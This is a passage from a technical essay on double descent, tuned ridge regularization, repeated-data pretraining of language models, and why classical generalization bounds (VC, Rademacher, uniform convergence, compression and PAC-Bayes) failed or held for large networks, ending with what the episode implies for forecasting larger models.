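Here $s_i$ is the singular value in direction $i$, which is zero if the examples don't cover that direction. The signal strength is $r^2$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. The first part of the numerator is signal lost to shrinkage and the second is noise. The same penalty, $\lambda=p\sigma^2/r^2$, minimizes every term, and each term then becomes

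$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2+\lambda}.$$

Without a penalty, a covered direction contributes $\sigma^2/s_i^2$ to the expected error, which grows without limit as $s_i$ approaches zero. The best penalty caps each direction's contribution at $r^2/p$. An additional training example never lowers a singular value, so with the best penalty it never raises the expected error. The proof holds for any number of examples and features, not only in the limit of large problems.

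With 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a signal strength of 5, the formula that Hastie and colleagues give for large problems yields these excess errors for the tuned penalty:

| Features | Minimum norm | Best ridge penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | infinite | 1.8 |
| 110 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The peak is gone. The error now rises steadily down the table because each row is a separate problem with more coefficients to learn.

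Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues studied model size on a single problem by giving the model a random selection of directions from a larger space. With the best penalty at each size, a larger model was never worse than a smaller one. In the example with 40 training examples and 100 relevant features, tuning the penalty removes the peak. The same large-problem formula gives a test error of about 0.93 with 38 features, compared with 25.7 without a penalty. The tuned error is lowest with all 100 features, at about 0.66, which is almost the same as for the minimum-norm solution.

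When the first few features carry most of the signal, Hastie and colleagues find that tuned ridge regression does best with about as many features as examples, which is where the minimum-norm solution does worst. They also prove that, for independent features, leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty as good as the best one when the problem is large. This method repeatedly fits all the examples but one and tests the prediction for the one left out, so a user doesn't have to know the noise or the signal strength.

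The same remedy worked on networks. Nakkiran and colleagues retrained the five-layer networks whose error on CIFAR-100 had peaked without added label noise, using different amounts of weight decay. The peak remained when weight decay was too low, but mostly disappeared when they used the best amount for each width. That amount varied with width, so a researcher who keeps one setting while enlarging a network can still find a peak.

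Tuning the penalty doesn't guarantee that error falls as examples are added. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with one reliable feature and one very noisy feature, in which the best error was below 8.157 with one training example but above 8.179 with two. The same penalty applied to both features, but the noisy one needed much more shrinkage. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proved that, for large problems under fairly general conditions, the error of optimally tuned ridge regression moves in only one direction as the ratio of features to examples increases, even if the new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

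Polson and Sokolov (2025) write in *Bayesian Double Descent* that double descent "may be partly a mirage" produced by choices about regularization. A ridge penalty corresponds to a Bayesian prior that favours small coefficients, and measures such as the VC dimension ignore the prior. "Mirage" seems too strong, because error really does increase at the peak when an unregularized model is the wrong size. But the results on tuning do show that the peak depends on regularization as well as model size.

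### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Tuned ridge regression always beats the minimum-norm solution if the features are independent with equal variance, but on real data the best penalty can be zero. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) predicted ten chemical measurements in the livers of 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive penalty was best. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried performed best for five of the ten measurements and nearly as well as the best penalty for four others.

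They reproduced this in a simulation with 64 examples, in which all the features were correlated and had the same effect on the answer. From about 600 features onwards, the best penalty was negative, and with 1,000 features it was −150. A negative penalty rewards large coefficients, which offsets some of the shrinkage the model already has.

Kobak and colleagues proved that adding a very large number of random features, with a total variance of $\lambda$, has the same effect as a ridge penalty of $\lambda$. Real datasets with thousands of features contain many weak directions that act the same way. If they shrink the useful coefficients too much, a negative penalty can undo part of the shrinkage. In the earlier benign-overfitting example, a weak tail with a total variance of 10 reduced the strong coefficients by about 9 percent. With that tail spread over 100,000 directions, an explicit penalty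 of −5 would lower the reduction to about 5 percent. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the same explanation for negative penalties.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, show that the best penalty is negative when there are more features than examples, the signal is strong relative to the noise, and the output depends mostly on the directions in which the inputs vary most. With fewer features than examples, the best penalty is never negative if new data follow the same distribution as the training data, but Patil and colleagues show that it can be negative if the distribution changes. In Hastie and colleagues' latent space model, the best penalty approaches zero as features are added, although the outputs contain noise. So regularization is most useful near the interpolation threshold,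 and a large model far beyond it may already be regularized enough without an added penalty.

### Why large models rarely show the curve

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) classify double descent as an edge case, a surprising effect that practitioners seldom encounter. They note that it generally does not appear in studies of how the error of language models and vision transformers changes with size. They suggest this is because practitioners regularize their models, both explicitly and through early stopping and stochastic gradient descent.

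A simpler reason applies to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), most of this training assumes a single pass over a very large collection of text. If each passage is new to the model, the error on it is effectively a test error. The model can't lower that error by memorizing the passage, and it can't reach zero error because most sentences could continue in several ways, so it never gets near an interpolation threshold.

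An experiment in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) helps to separate the two explanations. It trained billion-parameter models of two kinds: ordinary next-token models and diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens, weight decay brought no benefit and both kinds converged faster without it, so the models did not need an explicit penalty to avoid overfitting. Over 96 passes through a billion tokens, removing weight decay severely worsened the test loss of the next-token models but had little effect on the diffusion models.

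The single-pass explanation applies less easily to vision, because researchers have long trained vision models on the same images for many passes, often with data augmentation. Regularization is a more plausible reason for the missing peak in those models.

### When language models see the same text again

The supply of human-written text is growing more slowly than the demand for training data, so developers increasingly repeat it. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) estimates that a token on its second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. Its formula for the number of passes at which repeated tokens fall to half the value of new ones is about

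$$2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24},$$

where $D$ is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and $N$ is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is between five and six passes.

Overfitting returns when models train on the same data enough times. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the test loss for models of a fixed size was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest test loss sooner. Averaging models reduced the later rise, as the variance account of the peak would suggest, and four models averaged together did better than a single model twice as wide, using the same amount of computation.

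*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that too many passes over the data or too many parameters raised the test loss. For a model with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens of text, the best weight decay was 1.6, sixteen times the usual default of 0.1, and it allowed 16 passes instead of 8. Larger models needed still more weight decay, much as the CIFAR-100 networks needed a different value at each width. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also found that the default weight decay did not prevent overfitting in next-token models.

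*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) summarizes the harm from repeating data in a single coefficient. Changing the weight decay changed this coefficient by a factor of 29, while switching between two collections of web text changed it by only 5 percent. But stronger weight decay also raised the loss that models could reach in a single pass, so a setting that suits repeated data is a poor choice when new text is plentiful.

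*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* recommends remedies other than weight decay, including smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) and cutting the documents into different sequences on each pass. Combining several such changes moved the best stopping point from pass 20 to pass 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from pass 112 to pass 240 for one with 153 million.

Most of these results show the fall and rise of the textbook curve, without the second fall that defines double descent. The closest parallel comes from models trained on text that is only partly repeated. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who repeated a small fraction of the training data and found that the test loss did not change steadily in one direction.

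Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a much smaller dataset, could also produce an exact fit, because a large model can memorize a few thousand examples in a modest number of passes. Judged by size alone, such a model would usually be far beyond the threshold, but a short training run might stop just as the model begins to fit the last examples. The 2019 experiments on image networks with noisy labels found the peak at that point in training.

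## Generalization bounds that failed and bounds that held

Learning theorists had a more formal reason than the U-shaped curve to distrust large models. In the best-known generalization bounds, the upper limit on test error rises with model size. Other bounds, some nearly as old, don't depend on size at all, so whether double descent was a failure of learning theory depends partly on which bounds one considers.

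### What a bound promises

Suppose someone picks a classification rule first and then tests it on $n$ examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the rule's error rate on those examples is more than $t$ below its true error rate is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Training breaks this guarantee, because it picks the rule that did well on those same examples. The usual remedy is to cover every rule it could have picked. If there are $|H|$ candidates, the chance that any of them looks better than it is by more than $t$ is at most $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

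$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which holds for all the candidates at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The bound assumes only that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new data. It must therefore hold for the worst candidate rule and the least favourable data, so the true error can be far below the bound. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that the success of large networks doesn't refute classical theory, because the networks never met the conditions for its guarantees, such as choosing from a simple family of rules.

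Most families contain infinitely many rules, so theorists replace $\ln|H|$ with a measure of capacity. One such measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the family can label with two labels in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways if the points aren't in a row, but they can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension of a family with $d$ parameters is usually around $d$, as Gerbelot and colleagues note, but there are exceptions, such as the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

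Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give the usual form of the bound as

$$|\text{test error}-\text{training error}|\le C\sqrt{\frac{\text{VC dimension}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Take a network with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images. If the VC dimension equals the number of parameters and $C$ is 1, the right-hand side is about 5.7, so the bound limits the error rate to 570 percent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 100 percent anyway. Getting the right-hand side down to 0.1 would take about 165 million images.

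Much smaller networks have the same problem. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous on MNIST. Better mathematics wouldn't help much because, according to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the VC bound is already the best possible, up to a constant, among bounds that depend only on the family of rules.

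Rademacher complexity also takes the training inputs into account. Give each of the $n$ inputs a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the rule in the family that agrees best with these labels, and average over many random labellings:

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\max_{h\in H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

The value of $\mathcal R$ is 0 for a family with a single rule and 1 for a family that can match any labels. The gap between test and training error is at most about $\mathcal R$, plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows, so the bound is useful only if the family fits noise poorly.

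### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked how well standard networks fit noise. The network in the calculation above is one of theirs, a small version of an image network called Inception. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, and again after replacing every training label with a random one:

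| Training labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | random cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | neither | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | neither | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, 9.78 percent is about what guessing would achieve. Zhang and colleagues didn't change the training settings for the random labels, and training took at most a few times longer. Their networks also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network fit 95.2 percent of about a million random labels.

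They also proved that a two-layer network with only $2n+d$ parameters can fit any outputs for $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 parameters.

A network that can fit any labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so that bound is vacuous too. The last two rows of the table show runs with the same network, images and training procedure, but the error is 14 percent in one and 90 percent in the other. Any measure that depends only on what the two runs share has the same value for both, so it can't explain the difference. Such measures include VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability (the most that replacing one training example can change the result).

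Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the classical account fails even when restricted to the part of the family that training reaches. If that part were small and simple, training error would have to be close to test error, and the network would have failed to fit the random labels.

The experiment does not rule out complexity measures that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested do not explain generalization by themselves, since the network still predicted well without them.

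### Where uniform convergence breaks down

Theorists responded with bounds based on the trained weights, such as how far the weights had moved from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested several of these bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, using one example per training step. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by more than half but multiply the bounds by almost five. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

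Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all of these bounds. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to test error for every rule in a family simultaneously. Theorists usually prove this for some family and then apply it to whichever rule training picks. Smaller families give better bounds, so the best choice is the family containing only the rules that training would produce from typical datasets. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even for this family, the bound can fail completely.

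Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few informative coordinates, which determine its class, and a very large number of random noise coordinates. Training takes one gradient step from zero, so the weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier predicts correctly when its output has the same sign as the true label.

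With the scales they chose, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to this number for every input. For a training input, the noise coordinates contribute about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise. For a new input, the noise contribution averages zero. Its typical size is about 1 with a thousand noise coordinates per training example, so it very rarely outweighs the 4. The classifier therefore has almost no test error.

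If we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set, the informative part still contributes 4, but the noise contributes about −32. The total is about −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Yet the reversed dataset is exactly as likely to occur as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

Uniform convergence requires each classifier's error on every typical dataset to be close to its test error. Here the test error is nearly 0 and the error on the reversed dataset is 1. A bound may exclude a small share of unusual datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. If every classifier in the family has a test error of at most $\epsilon$, the tightest uniform convergence bound is still at least $1-\epsilon$.

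A nonlinear network with 100,000 hidden units behaved similarly when trained to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. Test error fell steadily with more data, but the network misclassified every point in a dataset made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained networks are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around their training points. These do little harm to predictions, like the narrow spikes in some models that overfit benignly.

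These problems are artificial, and uniform convergence could work better on other data. Nagarajan and Kolter also acknowledge that it may still work when training includes explicit regularization. Their proof covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from test error in either direction. A one-sided bound wouldn't have to account for a classifier that does worse on some dataset than on new data, but they knew of no easy way to make existing tools one-sided.

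### Restricted versions that work

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) confirmed that applying uniform convergence directly fails for overparameterized linear regression. When overfitting is benign, the minimum-norm solution has zero training error and a test error close to the noise variance, so the gap between them is also close to the noise variance. But the paper proved that any family likely to contain this solution also contains others whose gap is more than one and a half times as large.

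Negrea and colleagues instead applied uniform convergence to a stand-in, the minimum-norm solution for the same training inputs with the noise removed from the answers. Nobody could compute this stand-in in practice, but the theory only requires that it exist. Uniform convergence bounds the stand-in's error, and a separate argument limits how much worse the real solution can be. Negrea and colleagues argue that Bartlett and colleagues had implicitly used the same strategy in their theorem on benign overfitting.

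Koehler and colleagues instead restricted the family to solutions that fit the training data exactly and have a small norm. Theorists had long made the first restriction for data without noise, and Lijia Zhou and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that it might help with noisy data too. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and leaving out corrections that vanish in large problems, every exact fit with norm at most $B$ satisfies

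$$\text{test error}\le\frac{B^2\,S}{n},$$

where $S$ is the total variance of the inputs, or of the weak directions alone if there are few strong ones.

This bound is tight enough to explain benign overfitting. Fitting noise of variance $\sigma^2$ through the weak directions takes a squared norm of about $n\sigma^2/S$. Substituting this for $B^2$ gives a limit of $\sigma^2$, the lowest error any model can have.

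The limit also falls after the peak. In the earlier example with 100 training examples, independent features, a signal strength of 5 and a noise variance of 1, the squared norms of the fitted coefficients give these values:

| Features | Limit on test error | Expected test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 17.2 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

Both columns drop steeply from 110 features to 200. From 200 to 1,000 the limit keeps falling while the error rises, so even a good upper limit can move in the opposite direction from the error. Koehler and colleagues proved their result only for Gaussian data but saw no reason it shouldn't hold more widely.

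### Older theories that did not count parameters

Some theorists had rejected parameter counting long before 2016. In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved a generalization bound for neural networks that depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. The bound uses the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts a labelling only if the model can produce it by a clear margin. Small weights make such margins harder to achieve, however many weights the network has.

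The simplest example is a linear model. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the norm of the coefficients is at most $B$, Gerbelot and colleagues give the capacity as $B^2$, whether there are ten features or ten million. They therefore see no conflict between the success of huge models and classical theory. The size of a network was the wrong measure of its complexity, which they say theorists had known since the 1990s.

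Bartlett's result covers units with a smooth, S-shaped response, and Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to the piecewise-linear units now in common use. Although Bartlett had identified the right kind of quantity, newer bounds of this type were vacuous when Dziugaite and Roy evaluated them on networks trained with real data.

Bayesian statisticians, who start with a prior over parameter settings and update it with data, reached a similar view. In their approach, generalization depends on which functions the prior makes likely, and adding parameters needn't make those functions more erratic. Wilson quotes David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. In 1996 Radford Neal (not the Neal who re-examined the 1992 measurements) studied networks with infinitely many hidden units. With suitable priors, the network's output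 is a sum of many small random contributions and approaches a Gaussian process, a well-behaved probability distribution over functions, as the number of units grows.

The choice of prior can change whether a Bayesian criterion favours smaller or larger models. Wilson describes a widely used 2006 textbook by Christopher Bishop in which such a criterion favours a polynomial of intermediate degree, in line with the U-shaped curve. Wilson considers this an artefact of treating all the coefficients alike. In 2000, Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown that the same criterion can favour very large models under a prior in which higher-order terms tend to be smaller.

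### Training error plus compressed size

The bound for a finite family charges every rule the same price, $\ln|H|$. Instead, one can give each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow that rule a share $P(h)\,\delta$ of the total chance of failure. The same calculation as before then gives the countable-hypothesis bound:

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

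The family can now be infinite. The weights needn't be correct in any sense, because a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

A natural choice is to give more weight to rules with short descriptions. If a rule takes up $c$ bits when compressed, its weight can be about $2^{-c}$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ is then about $0.69c$. The bound becomes the training error plus a term that grows with the rule's compressed size, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in it.

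With 50,000 training examples and no training errors, the bound on the error rate is below 100 percent only if the learned rule can be described in about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The Inception network takes up about 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter. The bound would guarantee an error rate of at most 10 percent only if the network were compressed to about 180 bytes.

This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. A network that has memorized random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes must contain at least about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the images could use the network to recover the labels. That is over the 144,000-bit threshold, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that does no better than chance on new images.

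PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this approach from a single rule to a distribution of rules. The penalty depends on how far that distribution is from the prior. It is smaller around flat solutions because their weights can be specified less precisely.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. Starting from a trained network, they searched for a broad region of weights around it with low training error. For a two-class version of MNIST, the resulting bounds on the error rate were between 16 and 22 percent, and they apply to networks with weights drawn at random from that region. Bounds computed from held-out examples were about 3 percent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained error bounds below 100 percent on ImageNet by compressing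 trained networks, but describes them as "far from tight".

The best-known figure comes from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They made networks compressible by restricting training. All the weights were determined by a much shorter list of adjustable numbers, through a fixed random matrix that didn't depend on the data. They then rounded these numbers to a few levels and gave the most common levels the shortest codes. This produced two sets of limits on the error rate:

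| Dataset | Prior chosen without the data | Prior fitted to some of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6 percent limit on CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. The limit is valid but explains less than it seems to, because Lotfi and colleagues first used part of the training data to find a good prior and then penalized only the changes made after that. They themselves argue that such bounds explain no more than the prior does alone, since testing the prior on the remaining data, much like an ordinary held-out test, gives comparable limits. Their 58.2 percent limit, which uses a prior chosen without the training data, does bear on why the network predicts well. It is clearly below the 90 percent error of guessing but still far above the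 11 to 14 percent error of the Inception network.

### Wilson's case that nothing needed rethinking

In 2025 Wilson, a co-author of that paper, wrote that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", an obvious rebuttal to the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Wilson accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail, but objects to treating them as the whole of learning theory when countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds had been available for decades.

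The argument rests on what Wilson calls soft inductive biases, which allow any solution but favor simple ones among those that fit, rather than ruling out complicated solutions by keeping the model small. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that increases for higher-order terms. On three test problems, across a range of dataset sizes, it predicted as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15. A similar polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise exactly but gives reasonable curves for structured data. Wilson concludes that if neural networks require a new theory of generalization, this polynomial does too.

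Wilson's explanation of double descent is that beyond the interpolation threshold, all the models have about the same training error, but larger ones can be more compressible, so the generalization bound falls. The evidence is a plot by Lotfi and colleagues in which their bound follows the second descent.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves a gap. The bound is tight only if the rules that fit the data also have short descriptions, and they note that Lotfi and colleagues explain this by the large amount of structure in real datasets. The classical bounds for small families didn't need this assumption about the world. Description length also depends on the encoding, so a rule that is short in one encoding can be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that Wilson's theorem is a textbook bound for methods that trade fit against simplicity, and ask whether a learner guided by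 it is just using regularization.

Part of this objection seems too strong. The bound holds for any encoding chosen in advance, and anyone can measure the compressed size of a trained network without assuming anything about the world. If the network fits its data and the file is small, the guarantee follows. But the theorem doesn't explain why training ends at a network that compresses well, or why a wider one should compress better. Wilson calls the second question open and offers only some clues, such as the larger volume of flat solutions.

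The way Wilson's bound is computed matters for the claim that generalization never needed rethinking. Wilson trains the model, measures its training error and the size of its compressed file, and puts both into the formula. Someone who wants the bound for a wider network must therefore train that network first, and could then just test it. To predict the second descent beforehand, they would have needed to know how compressed size changes with width, which the theorem doesn't specify.

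Nobody seems to have used the countable-hypothesis or PAC-Bayes bounds to predict double descent before experiments showed it. Wilson traces the countable-hypothesis bound to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984, and PAC-Bayes dates from the late 1990s. Dziugaite and Roy computed their bounds in 2017, after Neyshabur and colleagues had shown that wider networks generalize better. The plot in which a bound follows the second descent appeared in 2022, four years after the experiments of Belkin and colleagues.

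Valle-Pérez and Louis derived a PAC-Bayes bound that doesn't need a trained network. It uses the probability that a network with random weights would produce the training labels. They tested it with 19 architectures on five image datasets, and it captured many differences between datasets, architectures and training-set sizes. But they acknowledge that it can't capture the effect of network width, which most double descent experiments vary.

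Work by Bartlett, MacKay and Neal in the 1990s gave good reason to doubt that a large network must predict badly. But it gave no reason to expect a peak in error, which an upper bound can't establish. Opper and colleagues derived the peak in 1990 by calculating the error of one method directly instead of bounding it.

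## What the episode says about predicting larger networks from theory

Statisticians expected large networks to predict badly, but the networks predicted well. What this implies for forecasts about still larger networks depends on whether the fault lay in the theorems, in the rule of thumb that people drew from them, or in applying that rule to models much larger than those they had tested it on.

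### Where the wrong prediction came from

No experiment contradicted a theorem of classical learning theory. The bias-variance decomposition holds for models of every size. The textbook variance formula $\sigma^2p/n$ assumes fewer features than examples, so it doesn't apply to models with more features than examples. The VC bound for the Inception network was vacuous, so any error rate was consistent with it.

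The rule of thumb was that beyond some size, adding parameters makes predictions worse. This is sound for least squares up to the interpolation threshold, and it still describes the left-hand side of many of the 2018 curves. The evidence for neural networks was always weaker, because variance had already dipped in the largest networks that Geman and colleagues measured in 1992.

The wrong prediction came from extending the rule past the threshold. With $n=100$ training examples, $p=50$ features and a noise variance of 1, the textbook formula correctly gives a variance of 0.5 at the training inputs. Extending it to 1,000 features gives 10, but the true value is 1, because a model that fits the data exactly reproduces each noisy answer, so its predictions vary as much as the noise. The formula for new inputs, $p/(n-p-1)$, gives −1.1 at 1,000 features, which is impossible for a variance, while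 the correct formula gives about 0.1. The rule holds only when $p<n$ and so supports no forecast about larger models, but textbooks mostly taught it without that condition.

A counting argument leads to the same forecast. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) takes its example from Bishop's 2006 textbook. Once a polynomial's degree is high enough, infinitely many polynomials pass through the training points, and almost all of them are terrible elsewhere. Large networks have terrible exact fits too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks classified nearly all the training data correctly but were right on less than 53 percent of new examples, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent. The count is correct, but the forecast also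 assumed that training picks an exact fit at random, and no theorem supported that assumption.

Optimization has a similar history. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that simple examples had suggested gradient descent would get stuck in poor solutions, which large networks mostly avoid. Step size is another case. If the training error is a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=25$ that factor is −1.5, so every step overshoots by more than the last. Training should therefore break down whenever the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that when a typical network trains on its whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature climbs to about $2/\eta$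 and stays near it. The calculation is correct for parabolas, but a network's error surface isn't one, and its shape pushes the weights back towards flatter regions.

### Whether scale always brings surprises

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in a series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*, that future systems will differ from today's in kind as well as in degree. An increase in quantity can cause this sort of change in physics, where a little uranium does nothing special but enough of it packed densely together starts a nuclear reaction. The series takes its title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

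Steinhardt gives four main examples from machine learning:

- Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from large datasets. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.
- More computing power allowed deep networks to overtake simpler methods that had beaten them at small scale.
- Large language models became able to do a task after seeing a few examples of it in their input. On one translation test, GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters.
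- In what researchers call grokking, networks fitted small mathematical datasets perfectly after 1,000 training steps but failed on new problems. After about 100,000 steps their test accuracy suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and expects trends to break more and more often. That expectation is itself an extrapolation, and if it is right, forecasts made by extending trends will become less reliable.

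Double descent is not on this list, and the argument fits only partly when extended to it. A rule that worked for small models did fail for large ones, and in linear regression it failed at a definite size. But Steinhardt is warning people who extrapolate empirical trends, and in this case those people did better than people who trusted the textbook. Also, nothing qualitatively new appeared at the threshold. The minimum-norm procedure is the same on both sides, and theorists can calculate the error on both.

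But Steinhardt also claims in the series that empirical findings generalize surprisingly far, so well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. Double descent is a decent example. Belkin and colleagues found the curve in small networks, and a year later Nakkiran and colleagues found it in ResNets and Transformers. The small experiments were a better guide to the large networks than the textbook rule, although they didn't show how much the peak in deep image networks would depend on label noise.

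### Three reasons not to be surprised

Wilson and others hold that the right theory existed and people ignored it. They are partly right, since physicists had derived the peak for linear classifiers by 1990 and Bartlett had a bound based on the size of the weights in 1998. But the right theory is much easier to pick out now than it was in the late 1990s, when someone who wanted to know about large networks would have found several theories with different implications and no obvious way to choose between them.

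The one clue was that the physicists had calculated an expected error, while the VC bound covered only the worst case. Simon and colleagues describe these approaches as parallel traditions and prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous guarantees about the worst case. Even so, applying the 1990 result to networks required guessing that a nonlinear network trained by gradient descent behaves somewhat like a minimum-norm linear classifier. The theory that justifies this guess for very wide networks dates from 2018.

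Others think the curve has little bearing on real systems. Jeffares and van der Schaar call it an edge case, and a commenter on Hubinger's follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around*, wrote that double descent appears only if you "train forever" and that with early stopping, bigger models and more data always help. "Always" is too strong, but this is a good argument about the peak. It is weaker for the second fall, because the textbook rule was wrong about large networks that fit their data exactly and still predict well, whether or not there is a peak at smaller sizes. An engineer can ignore the peak, but the rule's mistake still matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a theory.

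Another view is that practitioners already knew that larger networks tend to perform better. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* describes Belkin and colleagues as puzzled by practitioners' claim that "bigger models are always better". That report is second-hand, but Neyshabur and colleagues had published measurements of the trend in 2014, and others followed, so the trend surprised mainly theorists.

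However, the trend showed no sign of a peak, so someone enlarging a translation Transformer on a small dataset could have seen the test loss rise without knowing why. It also didn't explain why larger networks should do better, so people couldn't use it to tell where that would stop being true. In two of the survival models that Liu, Cai and Li studied, the loss rose sharply soon after the threshold. A trend pieced together from published successes also probably overstates the benefit of size, because a team whose larger network did worse has less reason to publish the result.

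### What AI safety writers concluded

In *Inductive biases stick around*, the AI safety researcher Hubinger focused on what the error curve implied about the solutions that training finds in large networks. All networks beyond the threshold fit the training data exactly, so a larger one can improve only because of which exact fit training favors. Hubinger argued that if training roughly favors simpler fits, then larger networks are simpler than smaller ones that fit the same data.

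Hubinger thought double descent showed that the preferences built into training would keep mattering as models and datasets grew, since past the threshold those preferences account for all the improvement. Some people had drawn the more reassuring conclusion that these preferences would stop mattering, because in Bayesian statistics the prior matters less as data accumulate.

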